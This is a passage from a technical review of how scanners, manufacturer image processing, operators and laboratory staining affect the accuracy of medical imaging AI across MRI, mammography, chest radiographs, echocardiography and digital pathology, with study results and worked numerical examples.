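Frotscher's team tested six algorithms that learn what a healthy brain looks like and flag anything unusual. The reconstruction-based methods try to redraw the scan as a healthy brain and flag whatever doesn't match. The feature-based methods compare features computed by a neural network with those of healthy brains. The training data included 2,976 T1-weighted scans of healthy people from six scanners.

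To test the effect of the scanner, the researchers compared stroke scans from machines in the training data with 227 stroke scans from other machines. They divided both sets into four groups by lesion load, the number of voxels with stroke damage, and compared Dice scores within each group. The group with the highest lesion load had 79 scans from machines in the training data and 77 from other machines.

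Frotscher and colleagues found that most reconstruction-based methods did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners when lesions were large. All but one of the feature-based methods were largely unaffected. Every algorithm did worse on smaller lesions, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scanners narrowed. In a combined analysis, lesion load significantly affected every algorithm, while the scanner significantly affected only two, Disyre and ANDi. The researchers concluded that lesion size influenced performance more than the scanner did.

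The scanner still matters. Disyre and ANDi, the two best algorithms overall, were sensitive to it, so a hospital choosing by average accuracy would pick a scanner-sensitive algorithm. The same number of wrong voxels also lowers the Dice score more for a small lesion than for a large one. If an algorithm misses 50 voxels and wrongly adds 50, it scores 0.95 on a lesion of 1,000 voxels but 0.50 on one of 100. When scores are already low, an unfamiliar scanner has less room to reduce them. The two groups of scans also came from different patients, who may have differed in ways other than lesion load.

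The researchers also tested the algorithms on healthy people, using one fixed threshold per algorithm. False positives were generally most frequent in a set of 139 scans from 1.5 T machines. The researchers attribute this to lower image quality and to the small number of 1.5 T scans in the training data, but differences between the groups of people scanned could also have contributed.

### What intensity normalization can correct

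If one scanner's values are a multiple of another's plus a constant, z-scoring (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) makes them identical. It therefore removes the arbitrary gain G but cannot undo a change in contrast.

If cerebrospinal fluid has a T1 of 4,000 ms, the equation above places gray matter 44% of the way from fluid to white matter in brightness at 3 T with a flip angle of 25°, and 56% of the way with a flip angle of 10°. Z-scoring can't remove this difference because it only shifts and stretches the whole brightness scale. Scaling each image between its lowest and highest values has the same limitation and also depends on just two voxels.

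Histogram matching can adjust brightness nonlinearly so that its distribution matches that of a reference scan. This can bring gray matter from 44% to 56%, but it can also remove signs of disease. For example, if fluid fills 15% of the reference image but 25% of the image of a shrunken brain, full matching gives only the darkest 15% of the patient's voxels the brightness of fluid. The next 10% are also fluid but take on the brightness of gray matter, which hides part of the tissue loss. Matching only a few points of the distribution reduces this problem.

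Bias field correction estimates the smooth variation in brightness across the image and divides it out. It cannot restore contrast that an uneven radio pulse has changed, and it may make a large, diffuse lesion fainter if the lesion looks like part of the bias field.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Z-scoring | Overall gain and offset | Contrast, bias field, noise, blur, distortion |
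| Histogram matching | Differences in the overall distribution, sometimes including disease | Bias field, noise texture, blur, distortion |
| Bias field correction | Smooth variation in brightness | Overall gain, contrast, noise, blur, distortion |

Combining preprocessing methods doesn't remove every trace of the scanner either. The random forest distinguished Cambridge from UK Biobank brain scans even after both bias field correction and intensity rescaling. The preprocessing steps must also be the same for every dataset. In Frotscher's benchmark, only some scans had bias field correction, so preprocessing may explain part of the difference between datasets.

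### Standard protocol, quantitative map or tolerant model

For patients who need repeated scans, a standard protocol is the safest choice. Seehafer and colleagues recommend doing follow-up scans on the same device with the same settings, and Bürkle and colleagues recommend keeping the same combination of scanner and software. If the software has to change, the hospital can run the old and new programs on the same stored scans. Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues (2026) compared programs this way, using scans of 47 adults, in *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry*. A shared protocol is less effective across different scanners. Seehafer and colleagues cite a study in which brain volumes still differed after the protocols were harmonized.

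Quantitative mapping measures a tissue property such as T1 in milliseconds, usually by combining several images with different timings. The scanner's gain cancels out, and the MP2RAGE maps that Marques and Gruetter describe are also unaffected by uneven radio pulses. But T1 itself changes with field strength, so a model may still receive white matter values of 646 ms from one scanner and 838 ms from another. Measured T1 also depends on the method. *White matter microstructure and longitudinal relaxation time anisotropy in human brain* notes that different methods give very different values for the same people on the same scanner, and *Towards a barrier-free anthropomorphic brain phantom for quantitative magnetic resonance imaging* lists published values for white matter at 3 T from 700 to 1,700 ms. A hospital that uses maps therefore also needs a standard mapping method.

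Most hospitals do not routinely acquire such maps. In *Quantitative mapping from conventional MRI using self-supervised physics-guided deep learning*, van Lune, Mandija and colleagues (2026) use signal equations like the one above to train a neural network that estimates the maps from conventional scans. Scanner effects that the equations omit could still affect the maps.

A developer who cannot control the hospitals' protocols needs a model that tolerates variation. In *Fighting the Scanner Effect in Brain MRI Segmentation*, Svanera, Signoroni and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 1,049 scans from 70 datasets and found no significant difference in performance between familiar and new sites. But FreeSurfer supplied most of the reference outlines. If FreeSurfer's outlines shift from one scanner to another, a network that reproduces the shift still gets a high score. The same concern applies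 to FastSurfer, which, according to *SIAM* (2026), was trained on FreeSurfer's labels for more than 1,000 people.

Varied training data does not guarantee consistent measurements. The developers of mdbrain trained it on about 3,000 scans from Philips, Siemens and GE machines and randomly altered the scans' contrast and resolution, yet its results still differed by 8% between two scanners. Before using such a program on several scanners, a hospital should ask how much the program's measurements differ when the same person is scanned on each one, and whether that difference is smaller than the change doctors need to detect.

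## Radiographs and mammograms: image processing by the manufacturer

A digital radiograph needs no reconstruction, but the manufacturer's post-processing makes it look very different from what the detector recorded. Most archives keep only the processed version.

### Raw and viewing images

The DICOM standard labels the two versions "for processing" and "for presentation". *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022), an edition published by the trade association NEMA, requires hospitals' systems to keep them in separate series so that nobody confuses them. The machine has already corrected the "for processing" version for defective detector elements and uneven sensitivity, as Goldring, Cooke and colleagues explain in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026). Researchers nevertheless often call it the raw image.

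Raw values are usually proportional to the number of X-rays that reached the detector, so the software first takes their logarithm. Suppose a lesion absorbs 5% of the X-rays that enter it. Behind thin tissue it lowers the signal from 1,000 to 950, and behind thick tissue from 100 to 95. After a natural logarithm, both drops are about 0.05, and doubling the exposure adds about 0.69 to every pixel.

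Multiscale contrast enhancement splits the image into coarse, medium and fine detail, changes the strength of each and adds them back together. It usually strengthens faint detail the most. Suppose the software replaces a contrast c, on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 × (c/100)^0.7. A faint mass with a contrast of 1 rises to 4 and a bright calcification with a contrast of 50 rises to 62, so the calcification goes from 50 times the contrast of the mass to about 15 times.

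The software sharpens edges by subtracting a blurred copy from the image and adding part of the difference back. Goldring and colleagues warn that sharpening or blurring can make the edges of a cancer and a harmless cyst look more alike. In mammograms, the software also brightens the edge of the breast, which would otherwise look almost black because the compressed breast gets thinner toward the skin and lets more X-rays through. Finally, a lookup table assigns a gray level to each pixel value, often along an S-shaped curve that gives the middle of the range the most contrast.

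### Why nobody can recover the raw image

An engineer who had the exact formula and settings could reverse some of these steps, such as the logarithm. But manufacturers keep these details secret, and NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024) makes the header field that describes the processing optional.

Even the manufacturer's formulas would not be enough to recover the raw values. If the lookup table turns all raw values from 9,000 to 9,015 into one gray level, it is impossible to determine which of them a pixel had. Noise reduction also discards information. Contrast enhancement depends on the surrounding tissue, so two pixels with the same raw value can receive different gray levels, and rescaling the whole image cannot make them equal again.

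A hospital that wants to reprocess old examinations for a new model therefore needs the raw images. Current machines can supply them. For example, Siemens Healthineers' *MAMMOMAT B.brilliant VA11 DICOM Conformance Statement* (2025) shows that this mammography machine can create and send both raw and processed images. But *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British breast screening program does not routinely store raw images because of the cost.

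### Settings and equipment

Machines of the same model can produce different images. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected header data from phantom images made on 498 British mammography machines. Each of the seven models had two to seven versions of the acquisition software in use. The 43 Siemens Inspiration machines had ten different processing versions or settings, and each of the five centers with Fujifilm machines had its own. The audit did not run any AI, so it does not show how much harm this variation does.

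Siemens machines operated at 80% to 150% of the standard dose. If relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, it is 18% lower at the highest dose than at the standard one. All the machines below the standard dose worked without an anti-scatter grid, a set of thin strips that absorbs X-rays deflected inside the body, and used software to compensate for the extra scatter.

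Detectors also differ in pixel size. Hickman and colleagues report 70 micrometers for Hologic and 100 for GE, so a calcification 0.2 mm wide covers nearly three pixels on a Hologic detector but only two on a GE detector.

Portable chest X-ray machines also change the geometry of the image. *PadChest* (2019) separates standing radiographs from those taken at the bedside with a mobile machine. For example, if a fixed X-ray source is 180 cm from the detector and the patient's heart is 10 cm from the detector, the heart is magnified by 180/170, or 1.06. If a bedside source is 100 cm from the detector and the heart is 18 cm from the detector, the magnification is 100/82, or 1.22. The same heart looks 15% wider at the bedside and might seem enlarged. Fluid around the lungs also looks different, because it collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient stands and spreads out behind the lungs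 when the patient lies down.

### Mammography AI by manufacturer

The largest evaluation with results for each manufacturer comes from Norway. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested the commercial system Vara, counting both cancers found at screening and those diagnosed before the next round.

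| Manufacturer | Examinations | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 599,358 | 0.927 (0.923–0.932) |
| Hologic | 237,105 | 0.921 (0.914–0.929) |
| Philips | 71,087 | 0.900 (0.884–0.916) |
| GE | 109,658 | 0.895 (0.882–0.907) |

The differences are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Siemens and GE. They may partly reflect differences between the groups of women, since all the Philips examinations came from a single breast center.

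An AI system may need different thresholds on different machines even when its AUC is similar. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023) tested Transpara on 17,777 examinations from one European institution. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on Hologic machines. But at the same threshold, the system flagged 13.6% of women without cancer on Siemens and 10.3% on Hologic, a gap far too large to be chance in a sample this size. Sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens and 81.8% on Hologic, but this difference could be chance because there were only 81 and 33 cancers, respectively.

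In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found a much larger problem in a Swiss screening program. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 examinations, and it scored each one from 0 to 100.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
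| Sensitivity at a shared threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity at the shared threshold | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of examinations flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% without lowering overall sensitivity. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. On the Philips machines, the AI still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists had missed two. Age and breast density do not explain the low Philips scores, which remained about 10 points lower after the researchers adjusted for both. According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That makes a lack of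 Philips images the most likely cause, but the study did not test this.

Hickman and colleagues tested the effect of the training data directly by training networks to recognize the quarter of women with the densest breasts, using images from 2,169 women each time. A network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on Hologic, 0.90 on Siemens and 0.56 on GE. One trained on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on GE but 0.63 and 0.68 on the other two. When the team retrained the Hologic network on five other groups of women, its AUC on Hologic images hardly changed, so random variation in training cannot explain these gaps. Density may be more sensitive to the manufacturer's processing than cancer detection is, because it depends on how much of the breast looks white, which the processing changes directly.

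### How Mirai learned to ignore the machine

Mirai, which Yala and colleagues published in 2021, estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from the four images in her screening mammogram. Mirai's developers trained it on 210,819 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital, according to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*.

They wanted its embeddings to contain as little information as possible about the mammography machine. To achieve this, they trained a second network to identify the machine from the embedding, and trained Mirai to make that harder. In simplified form, Mirai minimizes

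risk prediction error − λ × machine identification error

where λ sets how strongly the training penalizes traces of the machine. The second network also takes the woman's cancer outcome into account. Without that, Mirai might hide real signs of risk simply because women on one machine had cancer more often.

This method needs images from several machines and can suppress only the differences between those machines. If λ is too high, it may also remove useful signs of cancer risk.

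Mirai's results vary widely between populations. They are usually reported as the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of women in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who developed cancer sooner. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a C-index of 0.76 to 0.81 in American, Swedish and Taiwanese tests. In Mexico, *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on IMS machines, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. These figures don't isolate the effect of training Mirai not to recognize the machine, which would require a comparison with the same network trained without that step.

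### Chest radiographs, race and missed disease

Neural networks can recognize a patient's self-reported race from a chest radiograph. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, body mass index alone hardly predicted race (AUC 0.55), so body size does not explain how they do it. Other research has found that diagnostic models miss disease more often in some groups than in others. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as wrongly calling a patient healthy.

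Lotter (2024) linked the two findings using two large public collections of chest radiographs. The settings for acquiring and processing the images influenced a network's predictions of race, partly because these settings differed between racial groups in the original hospital data. A calibration that did not use patients' race reduced the underdiagnosis bias. Acquisition therefore seems to explain at least part of the bias.

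More recent evidence also points to the threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest radiograph models and found no significant racial difference in AUC. At a shared threshold, however, comparisons within each hospital showed a significant racial difference in the false positive rate for 114 models. The difference remained significant for 102 models when the comparisons also matched the radiograph's view, such as front-to-back. The view therefore explains little of the difference, but exposure and processing can vary within a view. The AUC test was also not very sensitive. In the within-hospital comparison, a typical model's AUC would have had to differ by about 0.066 between racial groups to reach significance.

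### What each remedy costs

Separate thresholds are the quickest remedy because they require no retraining, but setting them well requires many local cancer cases. The Swiss program had 5.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so collecting 100 cancers would take about 17,400 examinations on each machine. A software update can also make a threshold obsolete, as happened when one update at least tripled an AI's recalls. A hospital could instead choose thresholds that flag the same share of women on every machine, which requires no diagnoses but assumes that the women have similar risks. Radiologists would also have to remember that a score of 28 on one machine can be as worrying as 75 on another. No threshold can fix an AI that ranks cases poorly on a particular machine, and Blum and colleagues advise against using the AI on that machine.

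Training on several manufacturers' images can improve the ranking itself, but developers need labeled examinations from every machine. Hickman's network trained on equal shares of Hologic, GE and Siemens images was probably the best overall, but it did worse on GE images than the network trained only on GE. It had trained on only a third as many GE images, so more data might close this gap. Even a varied training set may not remove the need for separate thresholds, since Transpara's developers had trained it on images from four manufacturers, including both in the Spanish-led study.

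A simpler option is to adjust the viewing images before the model receives them. *LUMINA* (2026) matches the brightness distribution of the breast alone, ignoring the black background, and reports better results across several tasks. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) found that this approach worked better on two unfamiliar datasets than methods that adjust the whole image's spatial frequencies. As with histogram matching in MRI, the adjustment may remove real differences, such as unusually high breast density.

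Training on raw images avoids the processing that manufacturers apply for viewing, and Mackenzie and colleagues argue that raw images also change less over time. Differences in dose, detector and grid would remain. A Hologic image of 3,328 by 4,096 pixels takes up 27 MB at two bytes per pixel, so a program with a million four-image examinations a year would need about 109 TB of extra storage each year before compression. It would also need a way to send raw images to the AI while radiologists read the processed ones.

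Some tasks may not justify this expense. *A comprehensive tool for measuring mammographic density changes over time* trained software on 4,000 images per machine and found a correlation of 0.93 between its density measurements from raw and processed versions. For cancer detection, a raw archive becomes useful only after several years, because developers need a later screening to confirm that a woman was healthy. A screening program that might later train on raw images therefore has to start saving them years in advance.

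## Ultrasound: the operator and the device

In CT, MRI and radiography, a stored protocol fixes most of the settings. An ultrasound operator instead moves a probe over the skin by hand until the right structures appear on the screen. Images of the same patient can therefore differ between operators using the same machine, as well as between machines.

### What the operator decides

Much of the research concerns echocardiography, or ultrasound of the heart. Its standard views show slices of the heart from beside the breastbone (parasternal), near the heart's tip (apical) or below the ribs (subcostal). If the operator tilts the probe slightly in an apical view, the slice can miss the tip of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. The ventricle then looks shorter than it is, and no model can find damaged muscle at the tip because the tip is not in the image.

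The operator also sets the depth and the gain (overall brightness) and decides which clip or frame to save. This choice affects the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (largest volume − smallest volume) / largest volume

Suppose the ventricle shrinks from 120 to 60 ml, which gives an ejection fraction of 50%. If the saved frame comes slightly before the end of the contraction, when the volume is still 70 ml, the measured fraction is 42%.

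Display conventions also differ between hospitals. Anisuzzaman, Malins and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Comprehensive Echo Data to Power Artificial Intelligence Models*, trained networks on scans from the Mayo Clinic. The training videos of the apical four-chamber view came from Minnesota and nearby, and 84% of them showed the left side of the heart on the left of the image. The test videos from Arizona and Florida all showed it there.

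### What the device adds

The probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the body and records the echoes. At 2.5 MHz the waves are about 0.6 mm long, and at 10 MHz about 0.15 mm. Shorter waves show finer detail, but tissue absorbs them faster, so heart probes use lower frequencies than probes for the thyroid.

Each echo reaches the probe's elements at slightly different times. Beamforming corrects for these delays and adds the signals, which determines how sharp the image is at each depth. Echoes from structures too small to resolve interfere and produce a grainy pattern called speckle. Manufacturers filter speckle to different degrees, which changes the texture a network receives.

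The strongest echoes can be thousands of times stronger than the weakest, so the machine compresses them with a logarithm:

gray level = 255 × (1 + L/R)

L is the strength of the echo in decibels relative to the strongest one, so it is zero or negative, and R is the dynamic range the machine displays. An echo at −30 dB has a gray level of 128 if R is 60 dB, but 64 if R is 40 dB. Raising the gain adds a constant to every gray level. Z-scoring can therefore undo a change in gain or dynamic range, except where pixels have become fully black or white. It cannot undo a different speckle filter or gain that varies with depth.

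The machine or the operator may draw text or calipers (measurement marks) on the image. If sonographers measure only suspicious lumps, a network can learn to recognize the calipers instead of the disease.

### Predicting the loss on a new dataset

Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, trained a network on each of five heart ultrasound datasets to outline the left ventricle, then tested it on all five and on a sixth, Consensus. Each network had a Dice score of 0.89 to 0.93 on its own dataset but often did much worse on the others. The drop between two datasets also depended on which one the network was trained on. A network trained on the French dataset CAMUS scored 0.51 on the American EchoNet-Dynamic, while one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS.

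Differences in framing caused part of the loss. An ultrasound image of the heart is fan-shaped, and datasets differ in how much black background and text surround the fan. The researchers masked everything outside the fan, cropped the image to the fan and resized it without changing its proportions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Dice before | Dice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC-QU | EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.30 | 0.78 |
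| HMC-QU | CAMUS | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Unity | CAMUS | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EchoNet-Pediatric | CAMUS | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| CAMUS | EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Performance improved most where the network had done worst, but fell slightly for some pairs. As with the squashed fetal heads, preprocessing caused some of the apparent difference between devices.

A classifier could identify which dataset an image came from with a balanced accuracy of 97% both before and after z-scoring, so gain and dynamic range cannot be the main differences between these datasets.

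The manufacturer does not seem to be the main cause either. Within the Unity dataset, a network trained on Philips images scored 0.92 on Philips and 0.89 on GE, and one trained on GE images scored 0.91 on GE and 0.89 on Philips. Changing the manufacturer within one dataset lowered the score by 2 or 3 points, while a network trained on CAMUS lost 24 to 42 points on other datasets. However, the Unity test set had only 16 GE images, and only three of the datasets recorded the manufacturer of individual images. The datasets also differ in their patients and in how experts drew the outlines, so these results do not show that devices or operators caused the rest of the loss.

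The team also tried to predict the loss in Dice score before testing the network. For each new image, they measured how far its texture, sharpness and framing were from those of the training images. A model using these measurements explained 61% of the variation in the loss (R² = 0.61) on pairs of datasets not used to build it, with an average error of 0.08. Some of the measurements require an outline of the ventricle, which a new hospital would not have. Without those and the measurements of the fan, R² fell to between 0.42 and 0.48.

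A simpler method used only the distance between each pair of datasets in the segmentation network's embeddings. This distance correlated strongly with the Dice score (−0.94), but there were only 15 pairs. When the researchers left out CAMUS, the R² on held-out pairs fell from 0.85 to 0.37. A hospital can therefore treat a large distance as a warning that a model may perform poorly, but a small distance does not replace a local test.

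### Separating the operator from the device

In a crossed design, several operators each scan the same people on several devices, ideally twice. The team can then fit this model to a measurement or to the AI's output:

result = average + person + operator + device + interactions + residual

The table shows illustrative variance components for ejection fraction, in squared percentage points.

| Component | Variance | What it captures |
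|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | Real differences between people |
| Operator | 4 | An operator who gets higher values in everyone |
| Device | 2 | A device that gives higher values in everyone |
| Person × operator | 9 | An operator who has trouble with certain people |
| Person × device | 3 | A device that images certain people poorly |
| Operator × device | 1 | An operator who is less used to one device |
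| Residual | 6 | Differences between repeat scans |

Two scans of one person by the same operator on the same device differ only through the residual, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 6), or 3.5 points. It rises to 4.9 if only the device changes, because the device variance and its two interactions also contribute. It rises to 6.3 if only the operator changes, and to 7.1 if both change. In this example, a hospital would gain more from training its operators than from buying identical machines.

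The number of operators limits how precisely a study can estimate the variance between them. With three operators, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 40 times the estimate, even if the study measures each operator's average perfectly. With eight, it runs from about 0.4 to 4 times the estimate. Four operators, three devices and two repeats would require 24 scans per person, so each person may have to be scanned with only some of the combinations. The order should be random, because a sonographer who has just found the best spot on a patient's chest will find it faster the second time.

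### Handheld and cart-based machines

A handheld probe connects to a phone or tablet and costs much less than a cart-based machine. Anisuzzaman and colleagues list its technical limits as fewer crystals in the probe, a lower frame rate, no synchronization with the patient's electrocardiogram and no harmonic imaging, a method that reduces noise. Two studies compared handheld and cart-based devices by having the same sonographer scan each patient with both. A fully crossed design would also have a second sonographer scan each patient with both devices.

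Anisuzzaman and colleagues trained their model on cart scans and tested it on 625 patients scanned with both a cart and a handheld device. The root mean square error in ejection fraction was 6.4 percentage points on the handheld and 5.6 on the cart. The AUC for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less was 0.974 on the handheld and 0.981 on the cart. The sonographers always used the handheld second, which may have improved its results.

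*Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) tested the commercial program Us2.ai on 867 people with suspected heart failure in Glasgow, scanned first with a handheld device and then with a cart-based machine. The program returned an ejection fraction for 77% of cart scans but only 61% of handheld scans. Human readers averaged 77% for cart scans and 76% for handheld scans, so the handheld images were harder for the software than for people.

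The program detected an ejection fraction of 40% or less on handheld scans with 93% accuracy. But only 5.6% of the patients had an ejection fraction that low, so a program that never flagged anyone would be about 94% accurate. The program's sensitivity was 61% (95% confidence interval, 42% to 78%). *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* cites a similar range, 56% to 70%, from intensive care.

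### Software that guides the operator

Guidance software recognizes the view in the live image, shows the operator how to move the probe and saves a clip once the quality is good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the first such product, Caption Guidance, in 2020. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes its main trial, in which eight nurses without ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the left ventricle and any fluid around the heart, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle.

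*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of HeartFocus with another eight nurses and 240 patients. The nurses had half a day of training and up to nine practice patients. All their scans were good enough for the four main questions, as were all the scans by experts working without guidance. For the inferior vena cava, a large vein that returns blood to the heart, 78.3% of the nurses' scans were adequate, compared with 98.3% of the experts'. The software's developer funded the trial. Because no group of nurses scanned without guidance, the trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the training.

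AI guidance also works for lung ultrasound. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025), medical assistants, nurses and respiratory therapists used it to scan 176 people with shortness of breath. Experts rated 98.3% of these examinations as diagnostic, which was not significantly different from the rate for expert operators.

These trials measured image quality, as do most studies of guidance, according to *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. A good image does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and results can be worse outside a trial. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) followed ten nonexperts who used Caption's software in rural and remote Australia. They obtained diagnostic parasternal images in 72% of 181 people, apical images in 55%,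 and both in only 45% (81 people). Their standard was stricter than the Caption trial's, so the two results are not directly comparable.

In Australia, the odds of a complete scan were 2.9 times as high from an operator's eleventh scan onward, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between operators. A few people did most of the scanning, so the apparent learning curve may only mean that the busiest operators were better from the start.

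Guidance reduces the operator effect by helping people find a standard view and save a usable clip. It cannot make sound pass through air in diseased lungs, and obesity and mechanical ventilation also make the heart hard to see. Guidance does not remove the device effect either. Trost and colleagues tested HeartFocus with only one probe, so it may work differently with others.

Doppler measurements of blood speed also remain difficult because the machine measures only the part of the motion along the beam, which is the true speed times the cosine of the angle between the beam and the blood flow. If blood leaves a narrowed heart valve at 4 m/s and the beam is 30° off, the machine shows about 3.5 m/s. Doctors estimate the pressure difference across the valve as four times the square of the speed, so the estimate falls from 64 to 48 mmHg, and a severe narrowing can look moderate.

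### Images that never reach the test set

A test that includes only readable images overstates how well a model will do in ordinary use. In the HeartFocus trial, for example, 99.7% of the clips that the software saved automatically were of diagnostic quality, compared with only 40.5% of those that the nurses had to save manually. Of all 2,400 planned clips, including 38 that the nurses could not record, 90.3% were diagnostic.

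The same problem affects accuracy, because the handheld program's 61% sensitivity in Glasgow applies only to scans for which it returned a result. If it failed equally often in patients with and without a low ejection fraction, it would flag 37 of every 100 patients with a low ejection fraction, give 24 a falsely reassuring value and return no value for 39. The study also found that the program agreed with two human readings of the cart scan better than those readings agreed with each other, but this comparison included only the 410 patients for whom all three values existed.

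Anisuzzaman and colleagues included only patients whose scans passed an automatic view check on both devices. The small difference they found between handheld and cart devices therefore may not apply to patients whom the handheld could not image well enough to pass. Failure rates also vary between products and settings. *Multicenter validation study for automated left ventricular ejection fraction assessment* reports that another handheld program could analyze 91.5% of real-world examinations, although its ejection fraction estimates could differ from those of a standard machine by 15 percentage points in either direction.

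A hospital can look for these items in a study:

| Item | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Number of people eligible, scanned and analyzed | Exclusions before the test |
| Share of examinations rejected by staff and by software | How often the model gives no result |
| Rejections by device, operator and body size | Who is most likely to get no result |
| Sensitivity with failed scans counted as misses | Performance for everyone scanned |
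| Each operator's training and number of scans | Whether a few people produced most of the results |
| Who or what chose the saved clip | Whether someone selected the best images |
| Device, probe and software version | Which equipment the results apply to |

The consequences of a rejected scan depend on where it happens. A patient in a cardiology clinic can be rescanned on a cart-based machine the same day, but in a remote town the nearest sonographer may be hours away.

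## Digital pathology: stain and slide scanner, and how to correct for them

In digital pathology, researchers can scan the same glass slide on several devices, so they can measure scanner effects more directly than in ultrasound. The slides also vary because laboratories prepare and stain tissue differently.

### What the laboratory changes and what the scanner changes

After a biopsy or an operation, laboratory staff usually preserve the tissue in formalin, embed it in wax and cut it into sections a few micrometers thick. They then stain the sections with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. Pathologists call this combination H&E. A slide scanner photographs each section through a microscope, and software cuts the image into small square tiles for the model.

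*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) separates laboratory causes of variation from scanner causes. The table follows this division and also includes image focus.

| Source | Cause | Typical effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Fixation | Frozen and formalin-fixed tissue show different artifacts |
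| Laboratory | Section thickness | Thicker sections look darker, and more nuclei overlap |
| Laboratory | Stain batch and staining time | The balance between blue and pink changes |
| Scanner | Color response | The same dye appears in a different shade |
| Scanner | Focus | Nuclear detail blurs, sometimes in only part of the slide |
| Scanner | Resolution | Fine structures look sharper or coarser |
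| Scanner | Compression and image processing | Texture and edges change |

Small differences in how laboratories prepare slides can have a large effect on how much light the tissue lets through. If a 3-micrometer-thick section lets through 50% of green light, a 5-micrometer-thick section of the same tissue lets through only 31% (0.5^(5/3)).

A laboratory can isolate the effect of the stain by cutting adjacent sections from one piece of tissue, staining them differently and scanning them all on one device, although adjacent sections do not contain exactly the same cells. The public PLISM collection varies both the stain and the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes PLISM as containing sections of 46 human tissue types in 13 versions of the H&E stain, each scanned on seven scanners, for a total of 91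 whole-slide images.

### Site signatures in the TCGA collection

Developers have trained many pathology models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumor samples from many hospitals and tissue banks. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) showed that TCGA slides carry strong traces of the submitting site. For each of six cancers, they trained a network to recognize the site from the image, and the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network that received clinical characteristics instead of images averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the image network's performance.

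The traces may come more from laboratories than from scanners, because a central program digitized the TCGA slides, according to the PLISM-based fine-tuning paper.

*Biased data, biased AI*, a later analysis of 8,579 TCGA slides, reports that features from KimiaNet, a network trained to classify cancer types, predicted the site with more than 86% accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because TCGA gives each combination of institution and cancer its own site code, so recognizing the cancer may already narrow down the site. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each cancer separately.

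Stain normalization, which recolors slides to match a reference, did not remove the site signature. The AUC for recognizing the site stayed above 0.85 for every method and cancer tested. Normalization reduced some color differences but had little effect on texture. In a simulation, the researchers added an artificial staining change to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, which fell only to 0.934 when the images were converted to normalized grayscale.

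Site signatures inflate test results when developers split slides at random, because each site then contributes to both the training and the test data. A network can then use a hospital's stain as a clue to disease and score higher on the test as a result. The same confounding by site occurred with the pneumonia radiographs.

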